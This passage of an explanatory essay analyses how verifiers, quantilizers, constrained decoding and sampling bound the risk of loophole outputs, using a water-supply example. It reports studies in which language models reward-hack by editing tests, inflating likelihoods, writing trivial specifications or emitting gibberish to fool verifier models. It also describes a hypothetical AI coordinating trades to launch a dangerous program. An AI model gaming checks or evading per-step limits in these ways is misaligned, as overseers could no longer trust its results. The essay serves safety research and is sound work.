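| The city draws from | Loopholes are cheapest | Cost unrelated to harm | Loopholes are dearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 plans | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
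| The cheapest 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| The cheapest 200 | 5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| The cheapest 20 | 50% | 0.05% | 0% |
| The single cheapest | 100% | 0.05% | 0% |

Most real rankings fall between these. If 3 of the 10 loopholes are among the cheapest 200 plans, the risk is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. Keeping only the top-ranked plans multiplies the risk by the share of loopholes kept divided by the share of all verified plans kept, which here is 30% divided by 1%, or 30.

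The middle column is an average over possible rankings. If a city picks the cheapest plan from the same ranking every week, it uses the same plan each time, so it has a one in 2,000 chance of draining the wells every week and otherwise never does. If it instead draws a plan at random each week, it has about a 2.6% chance of picking a draining plan at least once in a year. One advantage of always choosing the same plan is that a hydrologist could review it.

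### A limit for quantilizers and none for maximization

A quantilizer inside the verified set draws from the top fraction q of the restricted distribution, ranked by proxy score. Its amplification factor combines two steps:

1. Verification raises the probability of a passing option x from P(x) to P(x)/P(S).
2. Keeping only the top fraction q raises it by at most another factor of 1/q.
3. So the system picks x with probability at most P(x)/(q P(S)).

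Adding this up over the loopholes gives a total risk of at most P(L)/(q P(S)). By the same argument as for plain sampling, the expected amount of any unmodeled harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/(q P(S)). With P(S) at 2% and q at 1%, this factor is 5,000. The city's loopholes have a base probability of 0.001%, so the risk is at most 5%, which matches the figure in the table when loopholes are cheapest. The verifier applies 5.6 bits of selection and the ranking applies another 6.6.

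The bound stops being useful once q falls to P(L)/P(S), which is 0.05% here, because it then allows a risk of 100%. Nobody at the waterworks knows where that point is, because they don't know P(L).

Maximization has no such bound, because it gives a single plan x a probability of one. The factor is then 1/P(x), and P(x) can be arbitrarily small. The factor is a million in the city's case only because the example has a million plans. If the engineers recorded each of 40 pump settings to one more decimal place, each plan would split into 10⁴⁰ slightly different ones. The factor for the cheapest plan could then become about 10⁴⁰ times larger, even though the water supply would be unchanged.

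Limiting the search restores a bound. Suppose the system samples n verified plans and takes the cheapest. A plan can be chosen only if it is in the sample, which happens with probability at most n × P(x)/P(S), so the factor is at most n/P(S). With n at 100, this is again 5,000, and if the loopholes are the cheapest plans, the risk is about 4.9%. Taking the best of a short random list is therefore about as safe as quantilizing. A solver that finds the cheapest plan directly has no such protection, because it doesn't limit its search to a random sample.

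### Why loopholes tend to score well

Suppose the city needs 100 units of water a day. River water costs $3 a unit to treat and aquifer water costs $1, and the neighbours' wells stay healthy as long as the city takes no more than 20 units a day from the aquifer. The cheapest plan that keeps the wells healthy takes 20 units from the aquifer and 80 from the river, for $260. But the specification doesn't cover the wells, so the cheapest verified plan takes as much from the aquifer as the pumps can lift. If that is 70 units, the plan costs $160.

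Each aquifer unit beyond the first 20 saves $2, so every plan that costs less than $260 is a loophole. The cheapest plan also takes the most from the neighbours, so ranking by cost puts the worst loopholes first.

Dropping a requirement can raise the best achievable score but never lower it. The best verified option is a loophole whenever the missing requirement would have ruled it out. If the wells could spare 90 units, the $160 plan would be harmless.

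Choosing cheap plans makes harms that come from waste less likely. For example, a plan that cracks the old water main with pressure pulses probably wears out the pumps and uses extra electricity, so it costs more than an ordinary plan. The ranking is dangerous when the safety check omits a harm that saves money, because it then favours plans that cause that harm.

### A score that only loopholes can reach

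In one experiment, loopholes could reach scores that no honest option could. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a small language model to write probabilistic programs, which describe statistical models of data, in this case three coin flips. Each program's score was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the flips it was given.

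An honest program divides a total probability of one among the eight possible outcomes. No outcome can have a probability above one, so an honest score, which is the logarithm of a probability, cannot exceed zero. But the programming language also lets a program add an arbitrary number to its own score or count the same data twice. Some programs scored between +7 and +20, and +7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100. The researchers capped scores at +20 to keep training stable.

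In the first of two runs, 64 of 17,522 valid programs scored above zero. Choosing a valid program at random would have returned one of these less than 0.4% of the time, but choosing the highest-scoring program would always have returned one. A few scores just above zero could be estimation error, but every program scoring above +3 contained an added score term. Some of these terms had names like "regulariser", which made them look like ordinary modelling practice.

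The model found the loophole quickly during *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to make its well-rewarded attempts more likely. A rough classifier had flagged under 1% of programs from seven untrained models. By the fifth training step, a stricter check flagged one of eight sampled programs in each run. These samples are tiny. The prompt had also listed the main loophole construct among those the model could use, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover it unaided.

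Karwowski and colleagues then designed a restricted language in which a program must use each data point exactly once and can't add to its score. They proved that every program in it has a total probability of exactly one. Maximizing the average score is then sound, because the program closest to the true distribution of the data has the highest expected score. However, the language also rejects many valid programs. By their count, 62% of 1,163 existing statistical models would fit the restrictions with at most minor changes.

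### Carey's experiments from 2019

Carey used three tasks in an early test of whether sampling from the top of a ranking, without a verifier, is safer than maximizing. Each quantilizer imitated only the best-scoring fraction q of demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
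| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Fell over instead of walking | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball so that it bounced forever | Somewhat worse |

According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". It outperforms the maximizers on every task, but it outperforms imitation only on Hopper.

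A proxy can be useful for imitation but dangerous to maximize, as in Hopper. When people controlled the simulated leg, attempts with more forward lean tended to go better, so imitating the attempts with the most lean meant imitating good ones. The maximizer wasn't confined to human attempts, and it found ways to lean forward without walking. In pinball, performance had no clear trend as q changed. Each setting had only five training runs, so the results are more an illustration than a measurement.

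### Reinforcement learning against a check

Unlike rejection sampling, reinforcement learning changes the base distribution, so the model carries what it has learned into the next task. A trick that works on many tasks can therefore keep becoming more likely.

A simplified example shows how quickly training can make cheating more common. Suppose each round keeps the attempts that pass and retrains the model to imitate them, and the next round uses fresh tasks. Suppose also that cheating always passes and honest attempts pass half the time. The odds of cheating then double every round. A model that initially cheats 1.2% of the time cheats about 28% of the time after five rounds and 93% after ten. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time instead, ten rounds only raise the rate to 3.4%. Training should therefore favour loopholes most on tasks that the model can't yet do properly.

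*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. The model must combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can also pass by changing the target or by making the test always succeed. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they always knew which passes were genuine.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on this task. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without being told to. After that, several models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on over 96% of problems, although Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated.

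When the researchers removed the cheats before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B cheated at a rate near zero throughout its reinforcement learning and got about 78% of problems right, more than under any other fix they tried. So the 1.2% of loopholes that the test let through seem to have caused most of the later cheating.

The cheating also spread to ordinary programming exercises. Among HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, Khalifa and colleagues measured the share that cheated, for instance by copying expected answers into the code. This share estimates P(L)/P(S) but leaves out honest mistakes. It rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model labelled the cheating and agreed only moderately to substantially with human labellers, but a tenfold rise is hard to explain as labelling error.

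#### Training against a proof checker

A proof checker doesn't prevent loopholes if the specifications are weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. The model got full reward for a program that verified and a tenth of that for one that only compiled. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

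Tan then read the trained model's programs for five of those problems. In one, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the program returned zero. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the program called it. This second program gives correct answers, so it isn't a loophole in the sense used here, but the reward still overstated what the model had learned.

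Tan used ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 to remove tasks with weak or leaky specifications, then trained again. Reward on unseen problems peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of training. We can't treat the difference from the earlier 58.1% as the share due to loopholes, because the new tasks were also harder and came from a wider range of sources.

When the model writes the specification itself, it can pass verification easily by writing one that requires nothing. *Re:Form* reports that its model learned to write weak specifications that trivially satisfied the verifier, until the researchers changed the reward. *SpecRL* (2026) gives trivial specifications a reward of zero, because they can otherwise earn more than a meaningful specification whose proof fails.

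#### Loopholes that random sampling would hardly ever find

Training can also find options that random sampling would almost never produce. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems, with a small language model trained as a verifier to judge its answers. After about 450 iterations, the rewards rose well above what GPT-4o's judgments would have given. The model solving the problems had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. A model imitating people who do mathematics would very rarely submit a brace as its answer. A rule-based verifier didn't have this problem in the same experiment.

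#### Comparing models with different training

The evidence for larger models is less direct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete properly or by a shortcut, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly imitation, took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning after the same kind of initial training, did so in 13.9%.

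The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison only suggestive. It also warns against pooling cheating rates from different studies, because the rates depend on the tasks and on whether the model can read the scoring code. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to a high cheating rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with it and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

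Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the shortcuts as easy as before. The rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5. Those two increases are too small to mean much on their own, but the overall pattern fits the idea that loopholes become more common when honest success is harder.

Teaching a model good values first may not be enough to stop it from exploiting loopholes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models trained to have a particular character still learned to cheat when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating on programming tasks.

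### Do KL penalties help?

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a trained model close to the original. They subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the original. Tan did not use a KL penalty in the first Dafny run, and neither did Karwowski and colleagues in the coin-flip runs.

For a reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the penalty does what one would hope, at least in theory. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each option's base probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then scales the total back to one. Every passing option gets the same multiplier, say w, so its amplification factor is

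w / (w × P(S) + 1 − P(S)).

This is always below 1/P(S) and approaches it as the penalty weakens. So the ideal result of training never makes any loophole more likely than rejection sampling does, though real training only approximates that ideal. Without the penalty, any policy that always passes gets full reward, including one that always picks the same loophole.

The penalty can fail badly with a proxy score instead of a pass or fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores with *heavy tails*, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. It proves that a policy can then have an average score as high as you like while its divergence is as close to zero as you like.

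Suppose a policy picks an option scoring above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average score is 1.5, and options that score above a million have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose a new policy raises that total to one in 10,000, making those options 10¹⁴ times as likely, and scales everything else down slightly. The average score rises above 100, because those options alone contribute more than a million divided by 10,000. But the new policy's divergence from the original is only about 0.0045 bits, since it behaves as before 99.99% of the time.

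If those extreme scores are errors, the probability of choosing a bad option has increased enormously with almost no penalty. A quantilizer would prevent this because it limits how much each option's probability can be multiplied. With a limit of 5,000, those options could have a total probability of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Quantilizing has a different weakness when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also examined random choice among options whose score is above a threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error has much heavier tails than the true value, raising the threshold eventually selects options that are no better on average than unselected ones, because nearly all of them passed due to a large error. Lowering q would then raise the cap on the city's risk without improving its choice on average.

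If the errors are independent of the true value and have light enough tails, choosing higher scores keeps improving the true value. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. When they also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, the highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 19 bits of divergence, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

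But the aquifer example violates the independence assumption. The cost estimate leaves out the damage to the neighbours' wells, and the pumping that causes this damage also makes the plan look cheap. This is a problem even when the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think their independence assumption probably fails in practice, and give an example where light-tailed errors that average zero still wipe out the benefit of selection, because the errors are large only for mediocre options.

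### When the base distribution has already changed

All the bounds compare the system with its base distribution. If the base model was trained against the verifier before sampling, the bounds still hold but may not mean much.

Suppose the city's original model imitates careful engineers. 2% of its plans pass the verifier and 0.001% are loopholes, so the risk after filtering is 0.05%. The developers then train it with reinforcement learning until 80% of its plans pass, and 4% of all its plans are now loopholes. The risk after filtering rises to 5%, because 4 in every 80 passing plans drain the wells. This is easy to miss if you look only at the filter, which raises the probability of each passing plan by a factor of just 1.25. Loopholes are now 5,000 times as likely as in the original model's unfiltered plans, and nearly all of that increase came from the training.

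Counting draws wouldn't reveal this, since the trained model needs only 1.25 draws per accepted plan on average. The engineers would need to compare it with the original model, which they may not have access to. A company that buys its base model from an AI developer usually can't find out which checks the developer trained the model against.

A base model can pick up loopholes without any reinforcement learning of its own. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the model learned them by imitating solutions that had passed a test. Engineers who build P from last year's verified plans would be training it in the same way.

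One remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the model cheats. Khalifa and colleagues did this and cut Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. The penalty was easy to apply because cheating on the training task always meant altering a file, but it would not help with the wells, since nobody is checking for that harm. The city could instead keep the verifier out of training and sample from the original model. This would take 50 draws per plan instead of 1.25, but the risk to the wells would be a hundredth as large.

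## Does checking each step give the same bound as checking the whole plan?

Checking each step does not give the same bound. The 1/P(S) limit on amplification holds when a system draws a complete plan, checks it, and starts over if the plan fails. Many systems build a plan step by step and redraw only the step that fails, which can raise the probability of a loophole by far more than a factor of 1/P(S).

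### A two-step plan

Suppose a water plan has two steps, choosing a source and then choosing a pumping schedule. The base distribution gives the aquifer (A) probability 0.9 and the river (B) probability 0.1. The verifier passes 1% of the schedules that follow A and all of the schedules that follow B. P(S) is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and 1/P(S) is about 9.2.

| | Base distribution | Checking whole plans | Checking each step |
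|---|---|---|---|
| A, schedule fails | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| A, schedule passes | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| B, schedule passes | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

The step-by-step system accepts A because some schedules after A can pass. It then redraws the schedule until one passes, without reconsidering A. This makes verified plans that start with A 100 times as probable as under the base distribution. If those plans drain the neighbours' wells, the risk is 90%, compared with 8% from checking the whole plan.

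The gap can be arbitrarily large. If only one in a million schedules after A passed, P(S) would still be about 10%, and the limit for whole plans would still be about 10. The step-by-step system would still choose A 90% of the time, so it would amplify the probability of the verified A-plans by a factor of a million.

In general, let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of base probability that the check lets through at each step of a plan x. The step-by-step system picks x with probability P(x)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × …), so the amplification factor depends on the path, and is 100 for the A-plans and 1 for the B-plans. Checking each step would be safer than checking the whole plan if all the loopholes came after B, but the engineers would have to know that they did.

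A system can check each step early and still keep the 1/P(S) limit, provided that it goes back to the first step after any failure. In this example, restarting takes at most 18 step draws on average. Redrawing only the schedule takes an average of 91, because finding a passing schedule after A takes 100 tries. Restarting is usually slower, though, which is why few systems do it.

### Masking in language models

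Language models write one token at a time. Developers often use *constrained decoding* to make them produce valid code or data. At each step, the software removes (or "masks") every token that would make a valid ending impossible, then scales up the probabilities of the rest. Popular software for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, has masking built in.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed how masking distorts a model's output. They asked a model for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Both digits are valid first tokens, so the model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues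 (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, calculate that if the model has no preference between digits, 00000 has a probability of 1/17 under whole-string rejection and 1/2 under masking.

Masking matches whole-string rejection only if every permitted token leaves the same chance of a valid ending. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this and measures how far real models are from meeting the condition. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For small sets of valid JSON (a common data format), the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

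For balanced brackets written by the model Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between whole-string rejection and masking was 0.996. Some set of valid outputs therefore has a probability of at most 0.4% under whole-string rejection and at least 99.6% under masking. If those outputs were the loopholes, masking would make it nearly certain that the model produced one. The bracket task is an extreme case, since the unmasked model produced a valid string only about once in ten million tries. Another test in the same paper gives a distance of 0.418 for the same grammar.

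### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies the probability of each next step by the chance that the base distribution would then complete a valid plan. In the water example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 1, which restores the 8.3% and 91.7%. But Nie and colleagues prove that computing these chances exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets. #P-hard means, roughly, at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult puzzle.

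Practical methods therefore estimate the correction. Park and colleagues start with masking and lower the estimate for a path whenever sampling exposes invalid endings along it. The estimates converge to the right values, but sometimes very slowly. On one programming problem, 1,588 of 2,000 corrected samples solved the task, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where convergence was slow, 69 corrected samples solved the task, compared with 363 under masking.

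Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, instead start with a masked sample and revise it repeatedly. Each time, they cut the text at a random point, write a new ending with masking, and accept or reject the result using the original model's probabilities. Every version is valid, and the distribution approaches the restricted one as the number of revisions grows. If the process stops early, some of the distortion remains.

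A third approach draws several plans step by step and gives each a weight of Z₁ × Z₂ × …, which cancels the extra amplification. It then picks one plan with a probability proportional to its weight. In the water example, the A-plans have a weight of 0.01 and the B-plans a weight of 1:

| Plans drawn | Chance of ending with an A-plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 10% |
| No limit | 8.3% |

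With ten plans, there is still a 35% chance that all ten start with A, and then weights can't help because there is no B-plan to choose. Lipkin and colleagues use weights to correct their token-by-token sampler. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies weights to incomplete texts so that unpromising ones can be dropped early. It also warns that if weights are applied only at the end, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the target distribution and the one that generates the samples.

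Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict the correction from information that the masking software already has. Averaged across grammars, the divergence from the restricted distribution was four to five times lower than with masking, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long. This is good for quality, but it doesn't limit how much probability any single output gains. The small model learns from 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar, which might include very few valid ones if the grammar is strict.

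Small errors in a correction can build up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses an example where a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability and the constraint forbids *c*. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 10% too high after every *a*. The system then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which makes a text of 100 *a*'s about 105 times as probable as it should be. If that text is a loophole, its amplification is about 105 times the 1/P(S) limit.

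The proposed remedy is an algorithm that, at each point, randomly adds a step or deletes the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimates for partial texts. In the long run, it produces complete texts in the right proportions even if those estimates are wrong, as long as the check on complete texts is correct.

### What whole-plan checks cost

Checking only complete plans can be very slow. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a model that writes random binary digits when the only valid output is a string of D zeros. Generating whole strings until one is valid takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average, while checking each digit and redrawing it if it is wrong takes 2D. For 20 digits, the first method takes about 21 million calls and the second takes 40. Starting the whole string over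 at the first wrong digit would take about 2 million. All three methods return the same string because only one output is valid here.

Real constraints can be nearly as hard to satisfy. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a model to write test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples fit the grammar.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of rejected draws without changing the distribution. After each draw, the method records the invalid tokens that the model could have written at each point. It excludes them from future draws and lowers the probability of the earlier steps that lead to them, which masking doesn't do. In tests on generating inputs for finding software bugs, the method was rejecting 70% to 95% of draws after 100 samples, while a simpler method that recorded only the failures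 it had drawn was sometimes still rejecting over 99% after 1,000.

### Filtering by predicted safety

Some systems filter each token by a prediction of whether the finished answer will be safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, *value-filtered decoding*, in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. A small classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe if a candidate token is chosen. The system draws candidates from the base model and takes the first whose estimate reaches a threshold c. If no candidate in a batch reaches c, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

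With perfect estimates and at least one permitted token at every step, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to give a safe answer. The paper also shows that if the base model is safe with probability p on every prompt, the filter interferes with at most c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p of the answers that would have been safe anyway. With p at 90% and c at 50%, this is about 11%.

A threshold would fix the water example. Any c above 1% blocks A, and each B-plan then becomes ten times as probable, which is close to the minimum of 9.2. But value filtering doesn't always keep amplification near 1/P(S). Suppose a plan has ten steps with two equally likely choices at each. One choice always leaves a 49.95% chance that the finished plan will pass, and the other leaves slightly more than 50% at first and 100% by the end. With c at 50%, the filter blocks the 49.95% choice every time and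 always returns the same plan. The base distribution produces that plan once in 1,024 draws, so the filter makes it 1,024 times as probable. Half of all plans pass, so checking whole plans would make each passing plan only twice as probable.

In experiments on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 76–86% to about 93%. The same language model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the figures don't cover harms that model overlooks. The theorems don't cover these unmodeled harms either.

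### Ten decisions in a row

Plans can also follow one another, as when the city draws a new pumping plan every week. Suppose each week's plan is independent of the others and passes with probability one half. Checking ten weeks one at a time then gives the same distribution as checking them all together, because no choice affects the chance that later plans pass. It also takes an average of 20 weekly draws instead of 10,240. It may be the only practical method, since the city can't redraw the plan for a week in which it has already pumped.

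However, each particular combination of ten passing plans becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. How much this matters depends on how the harm builds up:

- If the weekly harms simply add up, the expected total at most doubles. Unverified plans that cost the neighbours $1,000 a week on average would cost $10,000 over ten weeks, and verified plans would cost at most $20,000.
- If the wells fail only after ten weeks of heavy pumping in a row, the risk can rise 1,024 times. Suppose 10% of the base plans pump heavily and all of those pass. Heavy plans then make up 20% of verified plans, and the chance of ten in a row rises from one in 10 billion to about one in 10 million.

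An aquifer is probably closer to the second case, because the damage from one week's pumping depends on how much water is left after earlier weeks' pumping.

Taylor found the same problem with quantilizers. Suppose an AI plays two separate games, and in each it picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and the quantilizer draws from the top eighth. If it treats each game separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries, so a harm that occurs only with these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the quantilizer ranks pairs by their total score and draws from the top eighth of pairs, it accepts any pair with a total of at least 1.5. One in eight of those pairs has both numbers above 0.875, so the harm becomes only 8 times as likely.

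### Trades that spell out a program

In another of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the AI chooses its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI, it launches that AI through a series of ordinary trades.

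Each trade is at most twice as probable as under the base distribution, so if harms only added up across trades, this trader would be at most twice as harmful as a random one. But all the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, which is 2^1,000,000 times as probable as under the base distribution.

Independent random trades would essentially never encode such a program. The example shows that a limit on each step can't restrain an AI that coordinates its choices. A city that distrusts the AI proposing its plans would need a limit on the whole sequence. Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption about harm would permit independent choices and still rule out the coordinated trader.

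A limit on the whole sequence means the verifier can reject only a small share of plans at each step. If the city wants to avoid making any sequence of 52 weekly plans more than 50 times as probable, and the same share passes independently each week, the verifier must accept about 93% of the plans it checks. The city's verifier accepts 2%, which makes each passing 52-week sequence 50⁵², or about 10⁸⁸, times as probable.

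## Can the residual risk be measured?

The residual risk is P(L)/P(S), where P(L) is the base probability of a loophole and P(S) is the acceptance probability. Engineers can estimate P(S) from the fraction of draws that pass. P(L) is much harder to estimate because loopholes may be too rare to turn up in a sample, and people may fail to recognize the ones that do.

### Estimating P(S)

Suppose the city's engineers draw 1,000 plans and 20 pass. Their best estimate of P(S) is 2%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The lower end is the value of P(S) at which 20 or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the value at which 20 or fewer would. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to language models.

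The amplification factor 1/P(S) is therefore between about 33 and 82. If the engineers draw 100,000 plans and 2,000 pass, the range narrows to about 48 to 52. The verifier checks the plans, so extra draws take only computing time. But the estimate holds only for the kind of request the engineers tested, and P(S) could be much lower in a drought.

### How many plans would somebody have to examine?

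Suppose a hydrologist can always tell whether a plan would drain the neighbours' wells. She examines n verified plans and finds none that would. If the true risk were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ʳⁿ for small r. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so with 95% confidence the risk is below 3/n.

| Risk to rule out | Verified plans to examine | Base draws at P(S) = 2% |
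|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 150 million |

We get the same answer for the last row if we start from P(L). If the residual risk is one in a million, P(L) is 2% of that, or two in 100 million, and dividing 3 by P(L) gives 150 million draws. The verifier discards about 147 million of them, so the hydrologist has to examine only 3 million plans. At an hour per plan, that is about 1,500 years of full-time work. Testing the plans on the real aquifer, one a week, would take about 58,000 years.

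Whether a risk of one in a million is low enough depends on how often the system acts. At that rate, a city that draws one plan a week would drain a well field about once in 19,000 years. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a language model answering a million queries a day would give about one harmful answer a day.

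The 3/n limit also holds only if the engineers test a single verifier. If they test ten and keep whichever looks safe, they are more likely to pick one that did well by chance. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which uses samples to certify upper limits on the risk of language model outputs, accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the configurations it tests. With ten verifiers and a 5% total, each gets 0.5%, and the limit rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

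### Can cleverer sampling find rarer harms?

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often rare events occur in language models without drawing millions of samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem *low probability estimation*. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating how often a model's output fails a given test, even when failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

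Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text and asked how often a chosen token would be the predicted next token. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the chosen tokens' probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

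One type of method, *importance sampling*, draws from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then weights the results to correct for this. The other type, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme states would occur. One version splits each recorded state into two parts and combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

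Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both types of method beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, which can be impossible. ARC's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it's easy to calculate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

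In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which is about the worst possible error for a safety estimate. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. For example, six stages that each have a one in ten chance give a total probability of one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token, and they depend on an assumed distribution of the model's internal states.

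Sampling may eventually be unnecessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), another ARC project, reports a method that uses no samples and is more efficient than random sampling. So far it works for wide, simple, untrained networks.

#### When the request is fixed and the output is random

In ARC's experiments, the input was random and determined the output. For the city, the request is fixed and the plan is random. Angell and colleagues study this second case for chatbots. They make an unsafe version of a model by *steering* it, which means computing a direction from harmful and harmless examples and adding it to the model's internal activations. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

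Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times. Each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. A thousand of these samples contain about 100 occurrences, which add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability of one in 100,000. Sampling from the original would take 100,000 draws on average to produce this answer once.

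In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some kinds of harm, a finite sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error.

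In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request and extrapolate to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps toward the original model, they predict 0.01% for the next step.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The method predicted which of them would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts. The test involved sorting requests, which is easier than getting each probability right. The steady decline from one blend to the next is only an observed pattern, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

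#### A lower bound doesn't certify safety

These methods give estimates without a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues guarantee only a minimum value for the risk. Their algorithm explores the tree of texts that a model could write, starting with the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever it finds a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a running total. This total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search is poorly guided.

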